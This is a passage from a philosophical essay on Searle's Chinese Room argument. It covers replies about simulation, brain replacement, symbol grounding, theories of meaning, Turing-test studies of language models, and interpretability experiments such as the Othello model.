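- It *intrinsically realises* the computation when, in addition, the states that matter are the machine's own, so that each of them makes a difference to how the machine behaves.
- It *duplicates* another system when it also has the same physical make-up.

Searle treats anything short of duplication as simulation. There are relations between the two, and whether they are enough depends on what one is trying to reproduce. Getting wet requires water, but a song can be copied from vinyl to a digital file and remain the same song. Addition seems similar to the song, since a computer imitating an old adding machine gives the same sums, but this is disputable. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and that we add by using them.

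Simulated understanding might be real understanding, as a simulated song is a real song, or it might not be, as simulated water is not wet. Kanai and Ma, who write about consciousness, conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which structure it lacks. This is reasonable, but their opponents can ask in return why having that structure should be enough. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have shown that it is. They argue only that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, then anything with that organisation is conscious, even if we call it a simulation.

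The level of detail matters too. Andy Clark agrees with Searle that Schank's programs knew nothing about restaurants, but he thinks this is because they imitated thought at too coarse a level. A system that copied the brain's organisation at the level of its neural networks might be different. A functionalist can therefore think that the man with the rule book has the wrong sort of program.

### Replacing a brain bit by bit

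In 1980, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the cells did. You would presumably go on speaking as you do now, but if Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that includes the Chinese Room. A patient has a disease that destroys his nerve cells, and surgeons install an artificial cell beside each one that fails. Whenever an artificial cell receives a signal, a light goes on in a distant room, where Searle consults his program and works some switches. A radio link then makes the artificial cell release the right neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Searle gradually takes over the whole brain this way, though he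 and the patient don't know about each other.

The patient could stop understanding his own language suddenly or gradually. If he stopped suddenly, a single cell out of billions would make all the difference. If he stopped gradually, his understanding would fade while he went on chatting and insisting that he felt fine. Chalmers, who gives a similar thought experiment about conscious experience, finds such fading implausible when behaviour and functional organisation stay the same, and concludes that the experience would remain.

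This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that the chips would make a difference, but it is not a proof. By design, the patient will say that he understands whether he does or not, so his report is no better evidence than the operator's was in the room. Searle is still in an awkward position, because he relied on the operator's sincere report of understanding nothing and would have to dismiss the patient's equally fluent report of understanding everything.

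The story also doesn't show that running a program is enough for understanding. The patient has eyes and hands, and he ate hamburgers for years before the first operation. If he still knows what "hamburger" means at the end, his body and his past may be part of the reason. Someone could agree that he understands and still deny that a computer running the same program in a sealed room would understand anything.

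### Lerchner's mapmaker

Searle's argument about observers returned in March 2026 in a paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind, who says that its conclusions are his own and not necessarily his employer's. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports 28,304 downloads within six weeks, an unusual number for a paper on the philosophy of computation. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no program can produce consciousness, because there is no computation until a conscious being supplies it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

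1. A machine carries out a computation only if some mapping pairs its physical states with abstract states.
2. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept such as "red" is what an agent has extracted from many experiences of red.
3. So only an agent with experiences can supply the mapping. Lerchner calls this agent the "mapmaker".
4. Computation therefore requires a conscious mapmaker before it can exist at all.
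5. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness.

The first step is the standard account of implementation, which uses a mapping *f* from the machine's physical states to the states of the computation. If *p* and *p′* are two successive physical states, and *A* and *A′* are two successive computational states, the machine implements this step of the computation if *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. Lerchner's main concern is where *f* comes from. He accepts that a transistor settles at 5 volts without our help, but argues that somebody has to decide that 5 volts counts as a 1, and that 2.0 and 2.1 volts count as the same symbol although they are physically different.

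Lerchner illustrates this with a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages can represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock market prices. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these interpretations. Lerchner disagrees with the functionalist view that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

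Like Searle, he denies that this rules out artificial minds. He argues that a machine might be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of its program. He compares this to a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly but produces no glucose.

Bishop and Nasuto say that the core of Lerchner's argument is not new, and trace its ideas to several sources, including Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and being one. This seems right, but Lerchner adds the claim that concepts need experience, which turns Searle's objection that computation depends on the observer into a charge of circularity.

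### Does a mechanism need a mapmaker?

Describing something as a computer takes a conscious person, but so does describing anything else. Hearts pumped blood long before anybody had the concept of a pump. Unless computation is *only* a description, we can't infer what it can produce from the fact that describing it requires someone conscious.

Ma and Kanai make the most careful case that a running program is more than a description. They say that Lerchner treats three choices as one: which labels to use, such as whether to call a voltage "1" or a melody; where the system begins and ends, which variables to track and how to test them; and how finely to divide up the system's states. They agree with Lerchner about labels. A set of labels can't be wrong, because every set leads to the same predictions about what the machine will do. But an engineer who divides a circuit into the wrong parts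 will wrongly predict that cutting a certain wire stops the clock. Once the boundaries and tests are in place, they argue, the machine's responses determine the right level of detail, at least for anyone who has settled on a criterion.

On this view the melody example shows very little. Like Searle's wall example, it concerns a single series of voltages, but a real mechanism also has responses it would have given if someone had interfered with it. Ma and Kanai use these responses to distinguish a network that settles into stored patterns and corrects small errors from a table that lists the same outputs. If someone disturbs the network partway through its work, it recovers or moves to a different pattern in a predictable way, whereas the table has no corresponding steps to disturb.

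They admit that scientists have to choose the boundaries and variables, and that this choice can depend on the scientists' own theory. So the independence they defend depends on choosing well. This is a real drawback, but biologists face it too when they decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin.

Kanai had earlier summed up the reply as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." One of Bishop and Nasuto's two answers is that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type that many different systems could share, so somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection seems to apply equally to their own theory, that consciousness depends on metabolism, and specifically on living things' ability to keep producing and repairing their own parts. Metabolism in this sense is also an abstract type, which bacteria and people share.

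They also say that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one was alive, and that only the living one would have anything at stake in what happens to it. This may be important, but it is a claim about what a mind needs, and the argument about observers does not support it.

Ron Chrisley objects to a different step. He argues that computation might be insufficient for consciousness by itself and still be an essential part of something larger that is sufficient, just as driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix but can be part of how a team wins one. The same point applies to Searle, whose 1984 conclusion is only about programs "by themselves". Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone produce the effect and that the word "computation" only labels them. Their reply returns to the claim that computation is only a description, which Ma and Kanai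 deny.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because the voltage has crossed a threshold, not because something hurts, and that it would do the same if the symbols meant nothing. This is true, but a nerve cell described at the same level fires because charged atoms have crossed its membrane, not because something hurts. Kurzweil made this objection to Searle in 2002, arguing that the same reasoning would show that brains can't understand anything, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Lerchner would answer that experience just is a certain physical process in the brain, but a functionalist can say that it just is a certain organised physical process, which a machine might share.

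He also rejects the argument from gradual replacement. A nerve cell is a living thing tied into the body's chemistry and hormones, and a chip that copies only its electrical signals leaves most of this out. He compares such chips to mechanical hearts, which pump blood well enough but release no hormones, so patients often have subtle health problems. The comparison doesn't help him much, because doctors can tell that something is missing from a mechanical heart by the effects on patients. If a chip left out chemistry that mattered to a person's thinking, the person would eventually behave differently, and the chip would not be the perfect substitute that Chalmers describes. Lerchner needs a case where the missing chemistry removes the experience without changing anything the person says or does, and the mechanical heart is not such a case.

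### Consciousness or understanding?

Lerchner concludes that a program can't feel anything. Whether it can understand Chinese is a separate question for anyone who thinks that understanding need not be conscious. His argument connects feeling to understanding only in its second step, where he says that having a concept requires having had the relevant experiences. A program that sorts pictures by colour may find what the red ones have in common, but he counts the result as a position in a mathematical space, not as the concept "red".

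This is plausible for "red" but less so for "prime number", since nobody learned that concept by comparing experiences of primeness. It also makes Lerchner's argument less independent of a theory of consciousness than he suggests. He says we can settle the matter without a complete theory, as long as we know what computation is. But someone who thinks a system could have concepts without feeling anything will reject the second step, and an account of computation won't give them a reason to accept it.

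Lerchner concedes that a robot's sensors and limbs can solve what he calls the "referential aspect" of giving symbols a meaning, because they connect the machine's internal symbols with things outside it. He denies only that this would give the machine any experience. His concession matters more for understanding than for consciousness, because the best evidence that Searle's operator understood no Chinese was that he couldn't say what the word for "hamburger" refers to. If he lacked the link between words and what they refer to, nothing in Lerchner's argument prevents a robot from having it.

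## Can a body and a history supply meaning?

The operator can't say what the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to, and one likely reason is that nothing in the room has ever had anything to do with a hamburger. Most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen, cooked or eaten them, or have talked to people who have. Supporters of the robot reply want to give the computer the same opportunities. In Searle's description of their proposal, the computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the robot does something very much like perceiving, hammering nails and eating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that symbols get their meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things they apply to.

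Searle answers by putting the operator inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output arrives as digits on a ticker tape, and the rule book has extra rules for handling them. The operator has more work to do, but the digits don't help him learn what a hamburger is. Searle concludes that the robot has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

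The operator's ignorance is again evidence only about the operator. Like Cole's two speakers, the robot and the operator would give different answers. The robot might say in Chinese that it sees an old friend, while the operator sees only the walls of his room. And if the robot caused damage in Tokyo while the operator was busy with his notebooks, nobody would hold him responsible.

Dennett suggested using the operator's own body as the robot. Searle replied that the result depends on details Dennett had left out. If a rule tells the operator to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain sign, he will soon guess what the sign means, but then he is simply learning Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane also thinks the operator would work out the meanings before long if he acted among Chinese people. In both cases he learns because he can see the sign and the salt together, which he can't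 do when his input arrives on ticker tape. But a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain can't see the salt either, so it is unclear why the part of a system that does the processing should need to.

### Fodor's rejoinder

In 1980 Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have beliefs. But he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have them, and that connections passing through a man in the robot's head are not the right ones. Nobody yet knew which ones were. Searle had shown at most that one kind of connection fails, not that every kind does.

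Fodor is right about the inference, but he needs a reason to think that the man spoils the link. A message about a shipwreck is still about a shipwreck when a telegraph clerk passes it on in a code he can't read. If the man makes no mistakes, whatever the camera picks up will affect the robot's records just as it would with a computer in his place. By 1991 Fodor was arguing that in a real run of a program each symbol must directly cause the next step, with nobody in between, so the man isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of "zillions" of criticisms. Supporters of the robot reply don't need Fodor's argument, because they can accept that the link works with a man in the middle and say that the robot, not the man, understands Chinese.

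Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He thought we credit dogs with minds because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us. However, a complete account of a dog's nerve cells would presumably explain its behaviour too, and few people would then conclude that the dog had no mind. Searle needs a reason to treat the two explanations differently, and the only one he offers here is that dogs are made of similar stuff to us.

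### The Chinese-only dictionary

In 1990 Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself, rather than one borrowed from the people who read them. The problem is like trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every string of characters is defined only by more characters. A codebreaker who already spoke English might make some progress by looking for familiar patterns, but a first-time learner wouldn't have any.

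Harnad argues that some words must be connected to an ability to recognise the things they refer to and respond to them appropriately. Other words can then be learned from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. Harnad doubts that any machine could pass even a test of written conversation without such abilities. He also thinks a robot with well-grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding, so grounding is meant to explain what words refer to and may not explain consciousness.

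Being able to pick out hamburgers is relevant to knowing what "hamburger" means, but it doesn't explain what makes an internal state stand for them. Suppose a robot has an internal state, H, that usually becomes active when a hamburger is in front of it. Philosophers have offered three main accounts of what would make H about hamburgers.

### Relations to other states

On the first account, H stands for hamburgers because of its place in a network. It has links to states for beef, buns, eating and restaurants, and those have links to others. Rapaport's view that understanding is a kind of syntax, which he calls syntactic semantics, is a theory of this kind. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, sets it out in three theses:

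1. We usually think of semantics as a relation between two sets, such as words and things. But a system can form internal representatives of the things, and of their relations to the words. All of these then belong to one set, and relations within a single set are syntax.
2. A thinker has direct access only to these internal representatives, never to the things themselves.
3. We understand one domain in terms of another that we already understand. The chain ends with a domain that we understand in terms of itself, which again is syntax.

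Keller grew up deaf and blind, in what Rapaport regards as a sort of Chinese Room. She said the key to her success was learning that "everything has a name". Rapaport takes this to mean that she began to separate her internal representations of words from those of objects, and to represent the naming relation between them. He answers Searle's point about the camera by arguing that more symbols are all any thinker ever gets, so they must be enough.

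Although a brain receives only nerve impulses, people who understand "hamburger" have more than a certain pattern of impulses, because hamburgers caused some of them. Keller's breakthrough came when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Rapaport can say that she gained only a link between two internal states, but a causal theorist will reply that the link mattered because water caused one of those states.

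Rapaport's reply to the dictionary problem has the same weakness. He says that a dictionary may contain pictures, but a picture helps only a reader who can already see what it shows. He also says that the brain is itself a closed system of nerve firings, but causes outside the brain affect those firings. Bishop's chess program could equally well control coloured lamps, which is also a problem for Rapaport because the program's internal relations fit both subjects. He accepts that his theory may leave meaning somewhat indeterminate. That position is consistent, but it makes it hard to say that the operator lacks some definite fact about hamburgers that a Chinese speaker knows.

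The theory is more convincing for words like "and", which don't refer to any object. Perhaps a system means *and* if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electrical panel can have the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of true and false. They argue that the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B already mean something.

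### Causes

On the second account, H stands for hamburgers because hamburgers cause it. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 2007) describes the general view as the claim that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between, roughly, brain states and the world. Fodor held a version of this view. So did Fred Dretske in his earlier work, which started from the idea that one thing can carry information about another whether or not anyone reads it.

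A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows someone else, so their interpretation can't be what makes it a photograph of him. This counts against Searle's claim that symbols have no meaning unless someone outside the system gives them one. In 1981, Hilary Putnam took this reasoning further and argued that a brain that had always been in a vat, wired to a computer that simulated a world, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. Its word "vat" would not refer to real vats, because it had never had any contact with them.

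But every state has many causes. The causes of H include the hamburger, the light, lens and stream of digits between the hamburger and H, the cook who made the hamburger and the cow it came from. Vincent Müller makes this point about the word "gold" in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*. Jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks also help cause people's use of the word, but it does not refer to them.

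A simple causal theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose that in bad light a bagel sets off H. We want to say that the robot has mistaken the bagel for a hamburger. But if H stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for hamburgers *or* bagels in bad light, and the robot has made no mistake. Fodor's solution was that the bagel link depends on the hamburger link, because bagels set off H only because hamburgers do, while hamburgers would still set it off if bagels never did. On this account the robot has made a mistake, but the account doesn't explain what makes the dependence run in that direction.

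### Functions and Swampman

Ruth Millikan, and Dretske in his later work, explained mistakes by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has this function but fails to perform it.

H can have a function in the same way. Suppose the robot learned by trial and error, and H persisted because its activity in the presence of hamburgers helped the robot respond to them correctly. H then has the function of indicating hamburgers. When a bagel activates H, H has malfunctioned, as the diseased heart has, and the robot has made a mistake. H can stand for hamburgers even if bagels often activate it, because its meaning depends on why it persisted and not on everything that now causes it to be active.

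If meaning depends on history, something with no history has no meaning. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. This "Swampman" orders a hamburger and complains when it arrives burned, but neither evolution nor learning shaped anything in him. According to Dretske's later theory, he therefore has no beliefs, and his word "hamburger" is not about anything.

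This is hard to believe. A banknote's origin matters because people have agreed that it should. But we use beliefs to explain what someone does next, and Swampman does the same things as the original person for the same physical reasons. A supporter of the theory can reply that Swampman starts to acquire a history at once, and that after some weeks of learning his states will have functions of their own. The result is then less extreme but still as odd, because at some point he would begin to mean things by his words without noticing any change. Anyone who accepts the result also has to allow that a speaker's sincere sense of understanding can be wrong, which is as awkward for Searle as it was in the case of gradual brain replacement.

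Searle made a more general objection in 1980, when he told his critics that there is "no such thing as an intrinsic function" because things have functions only relative to people's purposes. He is probably wrong about evolutionary history, since a heart's pumping either helped animals survive or it didn't, whatever anyone thinks. But he could accept the history and still ask why a state that fails to do what earlier states did should count as *mistaken* rather than just different. One possible answer is that the failure is bad for the system, which would make meaning depend partly on outcomes that matter to it.

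### What are a language model's states for?

Dretske thought most machines were in Swampman's position, because engineers build them and they have no history of their own. But his theory seems to leave room for artificial systems that learn. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from a huge amount of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, this strengthens internal states that help with prediction and weakens those that don't.

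Training looks enough like selection to give a model's internal states functions. If a certain state becomes active when a text is about hamburgers, and training kept that state because it improved the model's predictions, then the state has a function, as a heart does.

The state's function is less clear. It might be to indicate hamburgers, or only to indicate text in which the word "bun" is likely to appear. Either function would explain why training kept the state. The same problem arises with animals. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, and its evolutionary history may not settle whether the state that triggers the snap is about flies or about small dark things. The case for hamburgers is stronger when training uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone who knows what is in a hamburger will prefer a true answer, so training can keep a state because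 it fits the facts about hamburgers. Finding out whether models have such states requires studying their internal workings.

### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning at all. On their view, words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this after mistaking a cricket bat in the window for an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners assume that she means the cricket bat and has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will judge that she said something false, because she meant an animal. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though everyone would naturally understand her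 differently. They then argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes are always needed to determine which one is in use.

They don't require the speaker to think about any of this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and it is enough that the first concept leads her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing similar. It gives "bat" the same code in both uses, and it is trained only to predict tokens. The same kind of model could learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its codes stand for words.

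The point about "bat" is correct only for the model's first step. In later steps the model combines the code for each token with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" near "cave" and "bat" near "cricket" lead to different internal states. These states may or may not function as Sita's two concepts do, but we can't tell from the initial code. The point about training would also rule out human thoughts about prime numbers, which people have even though natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction.

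Other philosophers reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She has heard nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about him. They argue that she can do so because she got the name from people who use it for him, and that a language model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, so a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do.

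Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but still produces meaningful copies of a book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, while a model responds only to statistical patterns. If another community wrote text with exactly the same patterns but meant different things by it, a model trained on that text would probably end up with the same internal numbers. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a model's meaning lies in those numbers alone. It is much less of a problem for a causal or function-based theory, on which the two models' words could differ in meaning because the models have different histories.

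Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, borrowed reference doesn't amount to understanding. The characters that Searle's operator hands out also have a long history of use among Chinese speakers, so one could argue that they refer to hamburgers, but he still understands none of them. A model's words could likewise mean something without the model understanding them, and only understanding matters for Strong AI.

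### Does grounding need a goal?

Müller thinks that a purely computational system could not begin to ground its symbols. If the symbols it works with already mean something, computation doesn't explain where their meaning came from. If they don't, the system has to acquire meaning without using attention, interest or intention, since these are already directed at things. He argues that this is impossible because too many causal chains lead to any use of the word "gold", and the speaker's desire to refer to that metal is what picks out the right one.

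By this standard, Searle's example is too generous to the computer. His operator wants to learn Chinese, knows that it is a language and knows that some of its symbols refer to things. A computer that only handles symbols has neither this desire nor this knowledge. According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, it will not acquire meaning because it has no desire to, and desire is a good candidate for what people have and computers lack.

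But a desire to refer to gold is itself about gold. If every meaningful state needed an earlier desire, no creature could have had a first meaningful state. Müller avoids this regress by allowing that some meaning may be innate. Evolution would then have given creatures meaningful states without any earlier desire, and a supporter of the function-based theory can ask why training could not do the same for a machine. Müller argues more convincingly that causal links alone are too numerous, so something has to make one of them matter more than the rest. A goal could do that, even a very simple one that involves no thought about gold.

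### What is left of Strong AI

We can see which of the three theories fit Strong AI by imagining the same program running in a robot that has dealt with hamburgers for years and in a sealed computer that has never had contact with them.

If Rapaport is right, two systems that run the same program understand equally well, provided that their internal relations are the same. His theory preserves Strong AI and also implies that Swampman understands English. If meaning instead depends on causes or functions, the two systems may differ in what they understand, so the program alone is not enough for understanding. Fodor accepted this conclusion in 1980.

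Boden sought a middle position, arguing that programs are not purely formal because each instruction makes the machine do something, which gives the program "a toehold in semantics". Müller replies that a vending machine also does something definite when someone puts in a coin and presses a button, and it doesn't need to understand a rule to do so. Even if Boden is right, what an instruction makes a computer do is very different from what "hamburger" means.

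Supporters of Strong AI can give up the thesis as Searle defines it and still hold that a computer could understand. Simon and Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program able to pass for a person in conversation *must* understand, but they still defended the weaker claim that people can build a computer that does understand, by the ordinary standards for using the word. Causal and function-based theories fit this weaker claim well, because a silicon machine can have sensors and can learn. Someone who holds one of these theories agrees with Searle that running the program isn't enough for understanding but, unlike him, thinks a robot with the right sensors and history of learning could understand.

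The function-based theory even allows for understanding in a sealed computer. Swampman resembles a person by accident, but engineers who copy a program from an experienced robot do so because its states worked. The copied states might therefore keep their functions, much as people who have eaten hamburgers for years still know what the word means when locked in a room. If such a computer understood Chinese, it would do so partly because of where its program came from, so a computer running an identical program that someone typed at random would not understand it.

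## What studies of language models add

According to the other minds reply, we should judge a computer's understanding by its answers, as we judge other people's. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He thought the Chinese Room runs a program and produces the right outputs without understanding Chinese, so understanding must involve more than those two things.

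Good answers can be evidence of understanding without constituting it, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection without being the infection. But Searle supports this distinction with the claim that nothing in the room understands Chinese, which the systems reply disputes. So he can conclude that good answers don't constitute understanding, but not that they are worthless as evidence of it. They are probably weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. Other people have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. A language model learned by imitating human text, so we would expect its text to resemble ours whether or not it understood any of it.

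### Machines that pass for people

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers for the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they first reported in 2025. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some language models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

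A later experiment with 205 online workers used fifteen-minute conversations and tested GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
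| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators who talked to GPT-4.5 with a persona picked it as the human over the real person almost three times out of four. This is less surprising given that they made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

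Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of models' training text. They had the model write its own role instructions. In 36 games, the judges identified the human correctly 17 times, chose wrongly 16 times and were undecided 3 times. With so few games, the judges may still have had a modest ability to tell the difference. Colloquial Finnish misled them most, because they took it as a sign of a human writer. People are still better at telling humans from machines in speech; *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

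Searle assumed from the start that nobody outside the room could tell the operator's answers from a native speaker's. Machines can now come close to this standard in short conversations, which makes his example more realistic but doesn't refute it. To learn more about whether machines understand, we have to look at how they produce their answers.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", that could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. Its makers write down and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message from the interrogator, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine's conversation would be excellent, but the people who wrote the collection would have done all the thinking.

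If the machine only had to answer single messages of 20 characters, chosen from 3,000 common Chinese characters, there would be 3,000²⁰ possible messages, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and the makers could leave those out of the collection. But if only one in a billion billion made sense, the collection would still have to cover about 3.5 × 10⁵¹ messages, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

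A lookup table that could hold a conversation would need an entry for every possible conversation history, because the right answer to "Why?" depends on everything said before it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* considers 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible. If it could behave exactly like a person who understands while understanding nothing, then behaviour alone does not amount to understanding, a point on which Searle agrees. But the numbers also support Searle's opponents, because they show that nobody could build the machine, so anything that does hold open-ended conversations must work in some other way. Good conversation is therefore evidence that a system has some compact method for producing it,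 though not evidence of what that method is.

### Why arithmetic needs a procedure

The operator could be asked for any sum, such as 7,823 plus 4,567, so he needs a general method, because no finite book could list every answer. A table of sums for every pair of numbers up to four digits long would need 100 million entries, and one for numbers up to twenty digits long would need 10⁴⁰. Since there is no largest number, a table for all numbers would be infinite.

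The method children learn at school needs only a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. For this question, the operator adds 3 and 7, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make 9, which he writes down. Next, 8 and 5 make 13, so he writes 3 and carries 1 again. Finally, 7, 4 and the carried 1 make 12, and the answer is 12,390. Longer numbers take more steps and scratch paper, but no new rules.

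The proof does not cover tests with a time limit. A person can type only so many digits in five minutes, so the number of possible questions is finite, and a finite table could in principle answer them all. Only the table's physical size then rules it out. This is enough to exclude such a table from any real machine, but it does not affect Block's point about possible machines.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* turns the contrast into a measure, called intelligence density:

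*I* = log *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of different answers a system can give that can't be predicted from one another, *C* is the length of a full description of the system, and density is log₂ *N* divided by *C*. A multiplication procedure takes about 800 bits to describe. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the procedure's density is roughly 6.6*n*/800, which grows without limit as the numbers get longer. A lookup table's density shrinks towards zero because every new answer makes the table longer. The paper defines a system as "knowing" a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

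The paper then argues that this refutes Searle's premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics, at least in subjects where we can specify which answers are correct. In those subjects, it claims, meaning is just the right operations in the right order. It leaves aside conscious experience and where intentionality comes from.

The measure separates a method from a list, but that isn't enough to answer Searle. An operator could learn to add Chinese numerals by the school method without ever finding out that they were numerals. He and his notes would count as knowing addition, and Searle would say that he never denied this kind of knowing. The paper also concedes that "the arrangement plus the domain constitutes meaning; neither alone does." If a program has a meaning only once somebody has specified the domain, then the program alone isn't enough for meaning, which is Searle's premise.

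### Reading the board

A language model might be something almost as shallow as a table of whole conversations, such as a tally of which words tend to follow which others. Researchers can check by recording the numbers a model computes as it works through a text and looking for patterns in them. A pattern might be present without the model using it, so researchers can also change the numbers partway through and see whether the output changes.

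The classic example is a small model that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can alter much of the board. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves such as "E3" and "C5", without a picture of the board or the rules. The training data excluded all games that started with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still produced legal moves in those games.

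To find out how, they used probes, which are small separate programs that learn to predict a fact about the board, such as the colour of the disc on E5, from the model's internal numbers. Simple probes, which only weight the numbers and add them up, did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. The board might therefore have been there only for an observer clever enough to extract it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this possibility to the jet streams in a climate model. A suitable program could pick them out from the model's numbers, but nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams.

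Nanda and colleagues removed much of this suspicion by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Even simple probes could then read almost every square correctly.

Both teams also changed the numbers inside the model that represent the board. Li and colleagues switched a disc from black to white, and Nanda and colleagues erased a disc that had already been played. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is very hard to explain if the model only continued familiar sequences, because the list of moves it had received had not changed.

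The model seemed to rely on its board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because few squares were left and a shortcut worked nearly as well. Othello is also a tiny closed world in which nothing is hidden, so success there doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of what happens in a real restaurant.

Another limit, which matters more for Searle's argument, is that the experiments do not show what makes the model's internal structure about Othello. They show that the model has the structure of an Othello board and uses it, but the same internal numbers would fit 64 lamps that switch colour by the same rules, just as Bishop's chess program could also control coloured lights.

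### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz fit such findings into a theory of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels. At the level of concepts, a system connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the level of facts, it connects things as they are connected in the world and may also track changes, as the Othello model does. At the level of principles, it replaces separate facts with a rule that generates them.

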